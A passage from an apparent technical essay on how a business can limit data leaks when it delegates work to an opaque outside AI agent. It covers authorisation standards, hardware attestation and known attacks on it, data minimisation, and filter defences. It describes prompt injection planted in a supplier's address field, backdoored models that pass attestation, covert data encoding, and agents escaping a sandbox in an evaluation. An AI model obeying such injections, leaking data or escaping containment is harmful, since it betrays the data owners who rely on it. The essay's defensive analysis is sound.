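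The underlying problem is that an untrusted message has influenced a trusted action. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally define freedom from such attacks and relate it to the integrity of information flow, the counterpart to the secrecy policies discussed earlier. In practice, someone has to decide which of an agent's actions an outside message may influence, because this can't be determined by a token.

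Fane would also keep credentials hidden from the model. The model sends a request for an action to a separate program, called a broker, which checks the policy, gets a credential, performs the action and returns only the result. An injected instruction then can't make the model reveal an access key. It can still make the model request the wrong action, and the broker will perform that action if the policy allows it.

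### Access rules for a task

Task-based access control, as AGNTCY describes it, is meant to limit an agent to what its current job requires. In the version that works today, an administrator writes rules about named tools. For instance, the manufacturer could allow the register search, deny edits to bank details and mark payments as "needs approval". When an agent tries to make a payment, the software halts the call and notifies a person on their registered device, naming the caller, the other side and the tool. The software checks the rules at every call, so a rule change takes effect at the next call rather than when a token expires.

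AGNTCY acknowledges that an agent's authority isn't yet tied to a task. It calls this standing authority, because the purchasing agent has the same rights whether it is vetting suppliers or ordering paper. Task-bound authority would apply to one task, under limits set by the person who approved it, and end with that task. Three parts are missing: a way for the sender to declare the requested operation in an A2A message, a link between an approval and A2A's authorisation-required state, and an agreed format for the resulting permission. The declared operation may only narrow what the sender could already do, because otherwise an agent could give itself new rights by declaring them.

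AGNTCY cites the security evaluation in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and reached Hugging Face's production systems. It argues that tying rights to an agent rather than to a task allows this kind of access. The example only partly supports this argument, because the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which they didn't need permission to exploit. Narrower credentials would mainly limit what the agents could do with any credentials they already had or found.

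### Which of these are standards

The IETF has approved token exchange, DPoP and mutual TLS for OAuth, and companies can use them now. They are general standards and include nothing specific to agents or tasks.

An IETF working group has adopted some other documents that are still drafts. One of them, Client ID Metadata Documents, addresses a practical obstacle to the scheme in the table. Someone normally has to register the compliance firm's agent with the manufacturer's login service before it can exchange a token, and AGNTCY notes that companies have to repeat this for every agent and every partner. Ten agents and twenty partners would require 200 registrations. Under the draft, an agent uses a web address as its identifier, and the login service fetches the agent's details and public keys from that address. MCP already recommends this method for clients without prior registration. Another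 draft, Transaction Tokens, carries fixed information about a request through a series of services, but only within a single trust domain, such as one company.

Most of the proposals written specifically for agents have less standing. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone revises it. The drafts by Fane and by Prasad and colleagues are individual submissions. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is another. It is meant to provide a consistent way to identify acting agents in different types of token, and its first version was due to expire on 1 November 2026. Fane cites two other proposals with the same abbreviation as his own, AAP, which suggests how unsettled the field is.

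The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done more to explain existing standards than to write new ones. A NIST post from August 2026 describes many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles for agents. According to Biometric Update, they call for agents to have their own identities and for access to be minimal, temporary and revocable. To stop a confused deputy, NIST wants companies to combine delegation, least privilege, a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. NIST concedes that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

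NIST plans a practical guide, but the project is still open for comment, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page by NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge. (SI, for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI.) The guide may not help much with A2A at first. The project's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists MCP among the relevant standards but not A2A. It also excludes external agents from untrusted sources from the initial work, so the manufacturer could expect advice about its purchasing agent sooner than about a compliance agent it found in a catalogue.

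| Status in 2026 | Examples | What they offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved IETF standards** | Token exchange; DPoP; mutual TLS for OAuth | Tokens that identify user and agent; binding to a key |
| **IETF working-group drafts** | Client ID Metadata Documents; Transaction Tokens | Identification without prior registration; context for a chain within one domain |
| **Individual drafts and research** | Prasad and colleagues; McGuinness; Fane; Zou and colleagues | Verifiable chains; a common format for actors; permissions that can only shrink |
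| **Working software** | AGNTCY's rules for named tools | Limits and approvals per tool, not yet per task |
| **US government guidance** | NIST's token guidelines (final); ten principles (blog post); practical guide (planned) | Advice on using existing standards |

### Data that needs no credential

All these methods take effect when an agent uses a credential. The register can refuse a search at 10:16, but it can't take back the results that the screening company's agent found at 10:12. If the agent stored them, it can keep them for years or sell them without presenting the token again.

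The 400 supplier records have even less protection. The purchasing agent sent them in a message, so the compliance firm's agent can read and forward them without a token.

The manufacturer could use tokens to send less data. Instead of attaching the records, it could give the compliance firm's agent a token that lets it look up three fields in the supplier database for an hour: name, country and registration number. The database would refuse requests for bank details and log every lookup. The firm's agent would still have a copy of every name it had looked up, and neither the token nor the log would show where those names went next.

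## Can attestation make an opaque agent verifiable?

The manufacturer doesn't know where its suppliers' names went because all its evidence comes from the compliance firm. Attestation is signed evidence from another source, either a party the client trusts or the hardware in the firm's server. How much it helps depends on whether the signed statement covers who runs the agent, how good the agent is at its job, or which program it runs.

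### Identity, skill and code

A registry attests identity by checking the compliance firm's documents and signing a statement that a certain key belongs to the firm. The manufacturer can then detect an impostor who signed an Agent Card with a different key. However, a dishonest firm can also pass this check, because its identity is genuine.

An outside party can attest an agent's skill by testing the agent and signing the result. An auditor might run 5,000 names through the firm's agent and certify that it missed 1% of the sanctioned ones. The manufacturer would learn nothing from this about copies of the data, but it would learn more about the agent's competence than from its own test with twenty suppliers, provided the firm still runs the version the auditor tested.

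Code attestation uses hardware to show which program is running. It could distinguish the leaking agent L from the honest agent H, even though both send their clients exactly the same messages, because L has to contain code that copies the records.

### Releasing the data only to a known program

Remote attestation of code requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, a TEE protects code and data even from the operating system and the computer's owner. Protecting data this way during processing is called confidential computing.

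In the compliance job, remote attestation could work like this:

1. The manufacturer, or an auditor it trusts, examines the compliance firm's program and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. This is the approved value, m*.
2. The firm loads the program into a TEE, and the hardware computes the fingerprint m of what it has loaded.
3. The manufacturer sends a challenge n, a random number that it has never used before.
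4. The program creates a pair of keys inside the TEE. The hardware signs a report that contains m, n and the public key p.
5. The manufacturer checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificates, checks that n is its own challenge, and compares m with m*.
6. If everything matches, the manufacturer uses p to encrypt the key that unlocks the 400 records, and sends it. Only the program in the TEE has the private key to open it.

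The rule for releasing the data is therefore:

report = Sign(m, n, p)

release the data key only if the signature is valid, n is fresh and m = m*

Without n, the firm could present an old report from when it ran H. Without p, it could run H in the TEE to get the report while L received the records on another computer. If a check fails, the manufacturer hasn't lost anything, because the firm has received no readable data.

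In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a related system. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's version of a TEE, together with a guardrail that filters what the agent reads and writes. Each signed report includes a fingerprint of the user's request and the agent's answer, so the user can tell which answer the report belongs to.

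The researchers then tried three kinds of tampering. The checks caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 to change the report and all 100 to change the answer. Any correct implementation should catch these, so the test is better evidence about their software than about the security of the hardware. Answers and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but still only about $0.19 an hour.

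This system would not protect the suppliers' bank details. Jin and colleagues wanted to prove that a guardrail had run, and they didn't try to hide the user's data from the agent's developer. Their agent also sent all its model calls to an outside provider. To keep the bank details from the compliance firm's staff, the model has to run inside protected hardware too.

### Why a known program can behave unexpectedly

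Suppose the compliance firm runs H, the fingerprint covers the model as well as the code, and the hardware works perfectly. A supplier has written in its address field that AI systems must send its complete record and those of similar companies to a URL for "verification." The model obeys, and the fingerprint still matches because nobody has changed the program.

Forough and colleagues make the general point that a TEE faithfully executes flawed behaviour. A model with a backdoor planted during training would also pass attestation, because the hardware measures only what the firm loads, not how it was made.

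Knowing the code is much more useful for a conventional program than for a language model. An auditor can read a conventional program and work out what it could do in every possible run, which a log of one run cannot show. Nobody can yet work out a language model's behaviour by reading its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. However, an auditor can read the conventional code around the model, and that code can limit the effects of the model's choices.

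For the compliance job, the code could enforce these limits:

- **Network access:** The program can connect only to the manufacturer and the screening company.
- **Onward calls:** Conventional code copies all 400 names from the records and sends them to the screening company in alphabetical order.
- **Memory:** The records stay inside the TEE, and the program erases them when the job ends.

If the model wrote the names in the onward calls itself, it could put an account number in a name field. If it only chose which of the 400 names to send, its choices could still encode up to 400 bits, enough for twelve ten-digit account numbers. Sorting the names prevents the model from hiding data in their order.

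With these limits in the attested program, the manufacturer has good evidence that the bank details can't reach a data broker, whatever the model decides. Without the limits, it would know only which unpredictable system has its data. It also needs the attestation, because otherwise it would have to take the firm's word that the limits are in place.

The model must not be able to switch off the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the TEE might bypass it. They suggest letting developers add only text, such as prompts, to the measured program.

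Forough and colleagues' Omega system enforces limits of this kind by checking each tool call against a written policy inside the protected environment. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on large shared computers. AEGIS goes further by attesting whether an agent's observed actions fit limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what a client wants to know, but the limits can only be as clear as the job. For example, "Check these suppliers" doesn't specify whether the agent may type a supplier's name into a public search engine.

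### Which parts of an agent the hardware can protect

Forough and colleagues assessed seven systems against nine security goals, such as keeping inputs secret and preventing changes to tool calls. Omega did best, fully covering five goals and partially covering the other four. None of the seven fully protected against side channels, which are indirect leaks through signals such as timing, or fully ensured that evidence is up to date.

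The table summarises their findings for each part of an agent.

| Part of the agent | What protected hardware can do | Where protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Hide them from whoever operates the computer | Hidden instructions still reach the model. |
| **Model and planning** | Keep the model and its prompts secret, and show which ones are running | It can't show that the agent's goals are sound or that the model was safe before loading. |
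| **Memory** | Protect the data the agent is working on | No deployed system protects the searchable long-term stores that agents use. |
| **Tools** | Protect login credentials and check calls before they leave | An outside tool can do what it likes with the data it receives. |
| **Other agents** | Show an agent which code its direct partner runs | No complete method exists for combining this evidence along a chain. |

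Speed is not the main obstacle. In measurements that Forough and colleagues cite, confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100, a processor for AI models, reduced the work done per second by 4% to 8%. Running a model on a device with Arm's newer protection added 22% overhead. These tests covered individual models, mostly with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the overhead when many agents share the same processors is unknown. Jin and colleagues measured longer delays because of encryption and the extra software that handled network traffic.

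*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, explains that a protected virtual machine on the computer's main processor holds the sensitive data before the H100 AI processor does, and has full power to configure the H100. An attacker who breaks into that virtual machine could therefore get the data without attacking the H100.

The compliance firm might also be able to restore records that its agent had erased, unless the design prevents this. According to Forough and colleagues, an operator may be able to return a protected environment to an earlier saved state.

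The manufacturer can extend the protection by one step if the compliance firm's program sends names only after the screening company has attested its code. The auditor can confirm that the program contains this check. *AI Identity* describes a scheme, CrossGuard, that lets Intel and AMD environments verify each other, so the two companies could use different hardware. Someone would still have to approve the screening company's program and every later company's program. A longer chain also needs rules about who may vouch for whom, when evidence expires and how to withdraw approval.

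A public company register probably won't attest anything to the compliance firm's agent. If the agent looks up a supplier there, the register's operator learns the supplier's name, and no hardware on the firm's side can undo that disclosure.

### Attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing mainly defends against a dishonest cloud operator who controls the computer's software, and Forough and colleagues treat invasive physical attacks as a remaining risk. This gap is serious for the manufacturer, because the compliance firm may own the server and be able to open it at any time.

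Two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, exploit such access. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that both use an interposer, a device that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. Both also rely on a weakness in the memory encryption of current server processors, which always produces the same encrypted text for the same data at the same address. With TEE.fail, the attacker records the encrypted traffic and works out secrets from these repetitions. With Battering RAM, the attacker extracts secrets by making several addresses point to the same piece of memory.

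On Intel's server processors, these secrets can include the key that signs attestation reports. With that key, the compliance firm could run L on an ordinary computer, sign a report that it runs H, and pass all of the manufacturer's checks.

Only new hardware can fix the encryption, and Sakurai considers waiting for it unrealistic in 2026. TEE Anchor instead checks who looks after the computer. A cloud provider, for example, signs a certificate for the unique number of each processor in its data centres. The client compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence, which takes about five milliseconds. A key stolen from another processor doesn't help an attacker, because the hardware maker's certificate links the key to the processor it came from.

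The manufacturer could then insist that the compliance firm rent servers from a large cloud provider, where the firm's staff can't install an interposer. The manufacturer would have to trust the provider's guards and suppliers, since Sakurai doesn't consider attackers who get into the provider's data centre. That seems reasonable, because the provider has much less interest in the bank details of the manufacturer's suppliers than a dishonest compliance firm would.

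Physical security isn't always enough, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret from which the processor derives its attestation key.

Faults in the software design can also undo the protection. Forough and colleagues report a 2026 attack on systems that run only part of a model in a TEE and use a shortcut to save time. The attack recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes. It harmed the model's owner, but clients depend on the same kind of engineering.

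### Proving the answer without special hardware

A firm can also use cryptography to prove which model produced an answer. Suppose the compliance firm commits to a model with secret weights w, which turns an input x into an output y. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that

y = f(w, x)

without revealing w. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose similar proofs that an agent has kept to the declared limits of a task.

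Computational overhead is one obstacle. Jin and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive compared with a TEE, but they cite work from 2017 and 2024 and give no current figure.

A proof would not rule out a leak, however easy it was to produce. The firm could return L's genuine answer and still leak x, because the equation doesn't cover what else the firm does with x. Proofs about the program itself have a similar gap. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that proving some code is safe doesn't show that the agent at the other end is running it.

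### SMCP, AttestMCP and InterSAGE

Three proposals would build more evidence into agent protocols. SMCP, by Hou and colleagues, and AttestMCP, from Maloyan and Namiot's *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), would extend MCP. InterSAGE, by Zou and colleagues, would work with both MCP and A2A.

| | SMCP | AttestMCP | InterSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | A registry verifies users, agents, servers and models, and issues credentials to them. | Platform vendors issue certificates after checking a server's web domain or software-library account. | A registry signs a card that names the developer, code, operator and setting. |
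| **Skills** | The registry holds signed descriptions of tools. | The certificate lists the kinds of function a server may offer. | The author of a skill or the provider of a tool signs a statement, which the registry can endorse. |
| **Running code** | The registry records a fingerprint when an agent registers. | No evidence | The registry checks a fingerprint when it issues the card. Hardware protection for the agent's key is optional. |
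| **Testing** | A worked example and a table that matches risks with safeguards | 847 attack scenarios | None published yet |

None of the three requires evidence of what an agent is running now. The compliance firm could register H, get its credentials and then run L with them. In InterSAGE's mutual attestation step, each agent only signs a fresh random number of its own, which is meant to show that it holds its key. Zou and colleagues assume that the software guarding the key is honest, and the compliance firm would normally run that software itself. Hardware that releases the key only to approved code could close this gap.

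The skill statements are also weaker than an auditor's test. In InterSAGE they mainly establish who wrote a skill and that the agent has permission to use it, so a bad sanctions-screening skill could still have a valid signature from its author.

SMCP adds information to each tool call, including who delegated the work and how sensitive the data is. A policy engine can then allow the call, refuse it, or allow it with conditions such as hiding certain fields. A tool's description can also state whether an agent may keep the results or use them to train a model. An agent could break that rule by secretly keeping the results, and the copying wouldn't appear in SMCP's log of calls.

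AttestMCP is the only one with experimental results. Maloyan and Namiot tested five tool servers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks succeeded in 26.4% of cases when the models called functions directly, 52.8% through MCP, and 12.4% through MCP with AttestMCP. AttestMCP's evidence consists of certificates and authenticated messages, although its name suggests otherwise and Forough and colleagues list it as using a TEE.

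The last figure probably overstates how well the proposal works. It includes an 8.7% success rate for attacks that spread from one server to another, which the researchers measured while blocking all data flow between servers. That restriction cut task completion from 94.2% to 61.8%. AttestMCP's stated default is to ask the user before data moves between servers. With that setting, 31.7% of these attacks succeeded and the models completed 87.4% of tasks. The researchers also assumed that users read these requests carefully, and they didn't test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

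The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the certificates. The largest improvements came from separating servers and from labelling requests that servers send to the client's model. MCP deprecated such requests in July 2026, so the labels now matter less. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that a server with a valid certificate can still return harmful content, so AttestMCP provides little evidence of how a server will behave.

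### What the compliance firm could still hide

A fingerprint is useful only if somebody knows which code it belongs to. *Crypto x AI* notes that the owner of secret code can prove that something ran correctly, but can't use hardware attestation alone to convince anyone that the code is trustworthy. If the compliance firm had to publish its matching rules, it would lose the secrecy that A2A is meant to allow.

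The firm could instead show its program to an auditor, who would publish the approved fingerprint. The manufacturer could then check the fingerprint without seeing the code, but would have to trust the auditor's honesty and skill. The auditor would also have to review every change to the program, because each one produces a new fingerprint. Weekly updates would require 52 reviews a year.

Jin and colleagues avoid most of this work by separating the public code from the secret code. The hardware measures a public program that enforces the rules, and this program then loads the firm's private agent. The firm can change its matching rules every day without changing the fingerprint.

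Because the rules are public, a dishonest firm can study them and look for ways around them. This is a danger with filters that judge content. One that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe material, even when nobody was deliberately trying to fool it. Fixed limits on connections and data fields suit the design much better, because knowing which addresses a program can contact doesn't help anyone make it contact others.

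*Crypto x AI* also suggests that a language model inside the TEE could inspect the secret code and release only a score. This would be quicker than a human audit, but the code could contain comments written to mislead the model, and the client could not easily check the score.

A public program with fixed limits seems the best compromise for the compliance job. The firm could hide its matching rules, prompts and model from the manufacturer, which would still know that the firm sends only names to the screening company.

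The firm would also be worse off if the program erased everything after each job, because the agent couldn't use one customer's report of forged documents to warn the next. The agent could read an existing file of such warnings, but it couldn't add to it without opening another route for data to leave.

Neither A2A nor MCP has a standard way to exchange hardware evidence, according to Forough and colleagues, so the two companies would have to agree on a method themselves. Many firms also lack the equipment or experience. In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders that Forough and colleagues cite, 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. The manufacturer could reasonably demand attestation from a long-term partner, but would have trouble getting it from an agent it has just found in a catalogue.

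## How can a client limit the harm when it cannot verify?

The manufacturer can't watch the compliance firm's servers, but it chooses what goes into the first message. If it never sends a bank account number, the firm's agent can't leak it, whether the threat is theft, carelessness or injected instructions.

### Sending less

Without account numbers, the firm can't spot suppliers that share an account, but the manufacturer can find those itself with a simple query of its database. If it wants the firm to weigh this clue along with others, it can send a code for each account instead of the number:

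code = HMAC(K, account number)

Two suppliers with the same account get the same code, and the firm can't recover the account number without the secret key K. A fingerprint without a key would be too weak, because a computer can quickly compute the fingerprints of all 10 billion ten-digit numbers and look for matches.

The manufacturer can also replace names with references such as "A17" and keep the list that links the two. This doesn't work for sanctions screening, because the firm has to check the names. It would work for finding strange payment patterns, which takes only dates and amounts, although the firm couldn't use anything it already knew about a supplier.

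For screening, the manufacturer can send the firm fewer names. Governments publish their sanctions lists, so the manufacturer could compare all 400 names with those lists on its own computer, using a very loose match, and send only the 30 or so that come close. The firm would learn nothing about the other 370, but it also couldn't check them against its private sources. It could still infer that the manufacturer has doubts about the 30.

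Finally, the manufacturer can split the job between two agents. The compliance firm gets the names, and a separate payments service gets the account numbers and checks that each account exists. A name matched with its account number would be more useful to a fraudster trying to divert a supplier's payments than either would be alone. The manufacturer needs a second contract and connection, and no outside expert sees the names and account numbers together.

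### How someone can rejoin split data

If both companies receive the same supplier numbers, anyone with both files can match the records in seconds. The manufacturer should therefore give each company different random references and put the records in a different order for each.

The remaining fields can still give the match away. Suppose both files include each supplier's country, industry and size, with 20, 10 and 5 possible values. That makes 1,000 combinations. If the 400 suppliers were spread evenly and at random, the chance that a given supplier shared its combination with no other would be:

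(1 − 1/1000)^399 ≈ 67%

Someone with both files could then match about 268 of the 400 suppliers. Real suppliers cluster in a few countries and industries, so the true number would probably be lower, but unusual suppliers would still be easy to match. The manufacturer should give each company only the fields it needs for its part of the job, and the two files should share as few fields as possible.

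Splitting also assumes that the two files stay apart. The compliance firm and the payments service might use the same subcontractor without ever communicating with each other, and under opaque execution the manufacturer might not find out.

### Answering questions instead of sending a file

In its guidance on AI agents, the Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one employee. Louck and colleagues propose something similar for their holiday-booking agent. It would ask the user's permission to share the free dates in the calendar, and the booking agent would never see the appointments.

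In the compliance job, the purchasing agent could send only names and wait for questions, such as whether a supplier is registered in Cyprus. This takes more messages, and the manufacturer's side has to be available to answer. It also offers no protection if the purchasing agent answers every question. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so 34 questions like "Is the account number above 5,000,000,000?" are enough to reveal any ten-digit number. The manufacturer therefore has to limit which facts its agent may disclose, because screening each question by how it sounds won't prevent this.

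Training can improve how an agent handles such exchanges. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a small trained model, Marin-8B-Instruct, often kept a secret by asking the other side to state its terms first. When it did leak, it usually volunteered unnecessary detail without being talked into it. The leaks were concentrated in bargaining, where a price limit or a deadline comes up naturally.

### How much agents disclose to other agents

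In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) tested AI assistants against outside agents that asked for too much. Each assistant had access to a user's emails, finances and medical history, and worked with an outside agent to plan a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package. In 611 privacy attacks, the outside agent asked for private details and gave a plausible reason. For example, it asked about the user's retirement plans to find a home that suited an active life. These attacks succeeded 37% to 88% of the time across seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another 253 attacks tried to make the assistant do something unwanted, such as cancel an appointment or buy a more expensive product, and succeeded 2% to 60% of the time.

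Agents also disclose too much when nobody attacks them. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight models in more than 300 scenarios where agents serving individual people had to coordinate. In one scenario, two users' fitness agents arranged joint workouts, and one had to keep its user's heart condition private. With no privacy instructions, agents of different users leaked 14% to 29% of the private facts, depending on the model. The rate was 40% to 67% when one user's specialised agents, such as a health agent and a social agent, worked together. The models completed 68% to 94% of the tasks.

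The higher rate inside one user's team also matters to the manufacturer, because if its payments agent passes whole records to its purchasing agent, the purchasing agent could disclose more to an outsider who asks.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models leak more, though both studies conclude that they do. In Wang and Jiang's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks (94%) and leaked less between a user's own agents than Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed 70%. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) also found that, in every model family it tested, the versions that reason before answering leaked less. A client shouldn't assume that a more capable model will leak either more or less.

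Privacy instructions did not reliably reduce leaks. Wang and Jiang gave the agents explicit rules and lists of vague phrases to use instead of sensitive facts. The average leak rate fell from 36% to 32% in scenarios with two parties but rose from 11% to 13% in larger groups. Some agents that would otherwise have said nothing about a user's health mentioned "some health considerations", an effect Wang and Jiang call the abstraction paradox.

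The paradox arises partly because their leak rate counts a vague hint the same as a full disclosure, and full disclosures fell sharply. A measure that weighted leaks by harm would probably show more benefit. El Yagoubi and colleagues define such a scale, on which a diagnosis counts twice as much as an email address, but their data record only whether a channel leaked. Instructions were much less effective at protecting facts that a reader could infer by combining several harmless ones.

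In bargaining, a simple program can do better than a model. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that negotiated for a user. Depending on the model, they disclosed a private fact or limit in 2% to 56% of the episodes in which the other side invented a reason to ask for it. The models represented their user faithfully in 6% to 75% of all episodes, while a cautious agent that followed fixed rules did so in 92%. Fixed rules suit a game with known moves, so the gap may be smaller in less predictable tasks, but sharing a supplier's registration number is more like the game than like those tasks.

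### Two filters around the agent

When a client relies on instructions, the model making the decision is also reading the outside agent's arguments. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) instead puts one filter between the assistant and the user's data, and another between the assistant and the outside agent.

The data filter is a separate model that makes private data less precise before it reaches the assistant. For example, a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". The filter receives only the data and a set of rules for the type of job, so the outside agent's messages can't influence it.

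The message filter works in three steps:

1. A model converts the outside agent's message into named fields, such as price or star rating.
2. An ordinary program deletes every field that isn't on an approved list and every value of the wrong type.
3. The program replaces any remaining free text, such as a hotel's name, with a label like "hotel_3".

Even if the outside agent tricks the model in the first step, it can't add a field that the program doesn't allow.

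In the compliance job, the approved fields might be a supplier reference, a verdict and a request for a registration number. A request for bank details "to rule out payment fraud" would have no field, so it would never reach the purchasing agent's model, and nobody would need to judge whether it was relevant enough to the job.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters on the ConVerse attacks. The table gives their results for GPT-5 in travel planning. Coverage is the share of the plan's required parts that the assistant completed during the privacy attacks.

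| Filters in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Other attacks that succeeded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| **Data filter only** | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| **Message filter only** | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| **Both** | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The message filter protected private data at least as well as the data filter, because it kept manipulative questions from reaching the assistant. Across all three types of job, the two filters together cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 84.7% to 10.2% for GPT-5 and from 72.9% to 16.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Task quality mostly held up or improved, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage in travel planning fell from 90.5% to 86.7%.

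These are large effects, but the test favored the filters. Two of the researchers also built ConVerse, and they used a model to derive the filters' rules from sample conversations that included 38 ConVerse attacks. The rules worked almost as well for users whose conversations weren't used to derive them, with GPT-5's attack success rate at 9.1% compared with 6.4%. An attacker who studied the filters for gaps might succeed more often than the ConVerse attacks, which Gomaa and colleagues wrote for unprotected assistants.

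With a cruder filter that passed or blocked each item whole, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded, compared with 5.5% with the two filters. The cruder filter failed to protect even data unrelated to the trip, probably because ConVerse puts private details in long emails that also contain useful information. The supplier database keeps bank accounts in a separate field, so simple blocking should work much better there than in the manufacturer's correspondence.

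Most of the remaining privacy failures disclosed too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. The data filter also treats each fact separately, so a region, a family structure and an allergy might together identify a person, much like the supplier's country, industry and size. The approach suits jobs with a predictable vocabulary. In open-ended work such as programming, far more of each message would be free text, and replacing that text with labels would make the message much less useful.

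The message filter also lets through false answers in the right format, as when the compliance firm's agent reports "clear" for a sanctioned supplier. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that false data is an old fraud problem, which commerce handles through legal liability, reputation and independent confirmation. They warn that not every future market for agents will have these safeguards.

### What the law requires of the compliance firm

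A contract can require the firm to disclose things that A2A lets it hide, and to pay if it breaks a promise. The manufacturer still can't use the contract to see what happens on the firm's servers.

In the European Union, part of that contract is compulsory. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 allows controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it requires a binding contract. The processor must:

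- use the data only on the controller's documented instructions;
- get written authorisation before it brings in another processor;
- impose the same data protection duties on that sub-processor, and remain fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails;
- delete or return the data when the service ends, unless the law requires it to keep them;
- give the controller the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits.

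The authorisation can be general, but the firm must then tell the manufacturer about any new sub-processor in time for it to object. The compliance firm's agent therefore can't lawfully pick a new screening company mid-job and send it personal data without that notice. The simplest solution is to list approved subcontractors in the contract and have the firm use ordinary software to stop its agent from using anyone else.

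The GDPR covers only data about people. Some of the 400 suppliers may be sole traders, and many records will name a contact person, but a company's own bank account details aren't personal data. To protect those details, the manufacturer has to write similar duties into the contract.

Regulators have started to apply these rules to agents. The AEPD published its guidance on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). Under the guidance, a company that provides an agent as a service is a processor if the agent handles personal data as part of the client's work. The client must document where the data goes, identify each outside party and its role, and consider the chain of sub-processors.

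The compliance firm's role may still be unclear. If it keeps one client's report of forged documents to warn the next client, it is using the data for its own purpose and would probably be a controller for that use. In a report, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists uncertainty about these roles among the new risks of AI agents. The report has less weight than AEPD's guidance because, as Inside Privacy points out, it states that it isn't meant as guidance. But the ICO is clear that companies can't blame their software. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes its view that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". If the purchasing agent sends whole records when names would do, the manufacturer is responsible.

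### Audits and the price of a leak

When a failure could seriously affect people, AEPD advises clients to gather evidence beyond the formal requirements, for example by running tests and studying incidents that other clients have reported. An auditor can also examine evidence that the agent's messages would not point to, such as the firm's network records, payments to subcontractors and unexplained income.

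Liability discourages deliberate leaks only if the firm expects to lose more than it gains. If the firm earns *g* from selling the records, and the manufacturer has a probability *p* of catching it and collecting a penalty *L*, selling doesn't pay when:

p × L > g

Suppose a data broker offers €10,000 for a client's data. If planted records are the only way to detect the sale, the chance of detection, *p*, might be anywhere from 1% to 39%. To deter the sale, the contract's penalty would have to exceed €1 million at 1%, but only about €26,000 at 39%. An audit that raises the chance of detection can therefore deter a sale as well as a much larger penalty can.

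A huge penalty also does little to deter a firm with no assets, so the manufacturer may want proof of insurance, at least against accidents. Penalties work differently for accidents, because the firm gains nothing from them. Liability gives the firm a reason to install filters and limits, but it can't deter a model from obeying an instruction hidden in a supplier's address.

### When reputation fails

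People often choose a supplier by its reputation, and a marketplace could publish ratings of agents. Ratings work fairly well for judging competence. If the compliance firm's agent confuses innocent companies with sanctioned ones, its clients will notice and say so.

They are much weaker evidence of conduct, because a leaking agent can earn the same five stars as an honest one.

When a leak is discovered, the wrong company may get the bad rating, because everyone who held the records can blame the others. Deng and colleagues expect failures that spread through networks of agents to be hard to trace, and a longer chain adds more parties that could be responsible.

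A bad rating must also be hard to escape. An attacker who can register a new web domain, create a new key and publish a new Agent Card in an afternoon loses little by abandoning the old name. A marketplace could require a verified legal identity, hold a deposit or restrict newcomers to small jobs. These measures make it harder for an attacker to start over, but they also burden honest newcomers. If the marketplace only restricts newcomers to small jobs, an attacker can wait until it is offered a large one.

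Reputation is therefore most useful when the operator is an established company with a good name to protect, when each client can trace the data it gives out, and when a court has jurisdiction over the company. An agent from an open catalogue may meet none of these conditions.

### The case for sending more

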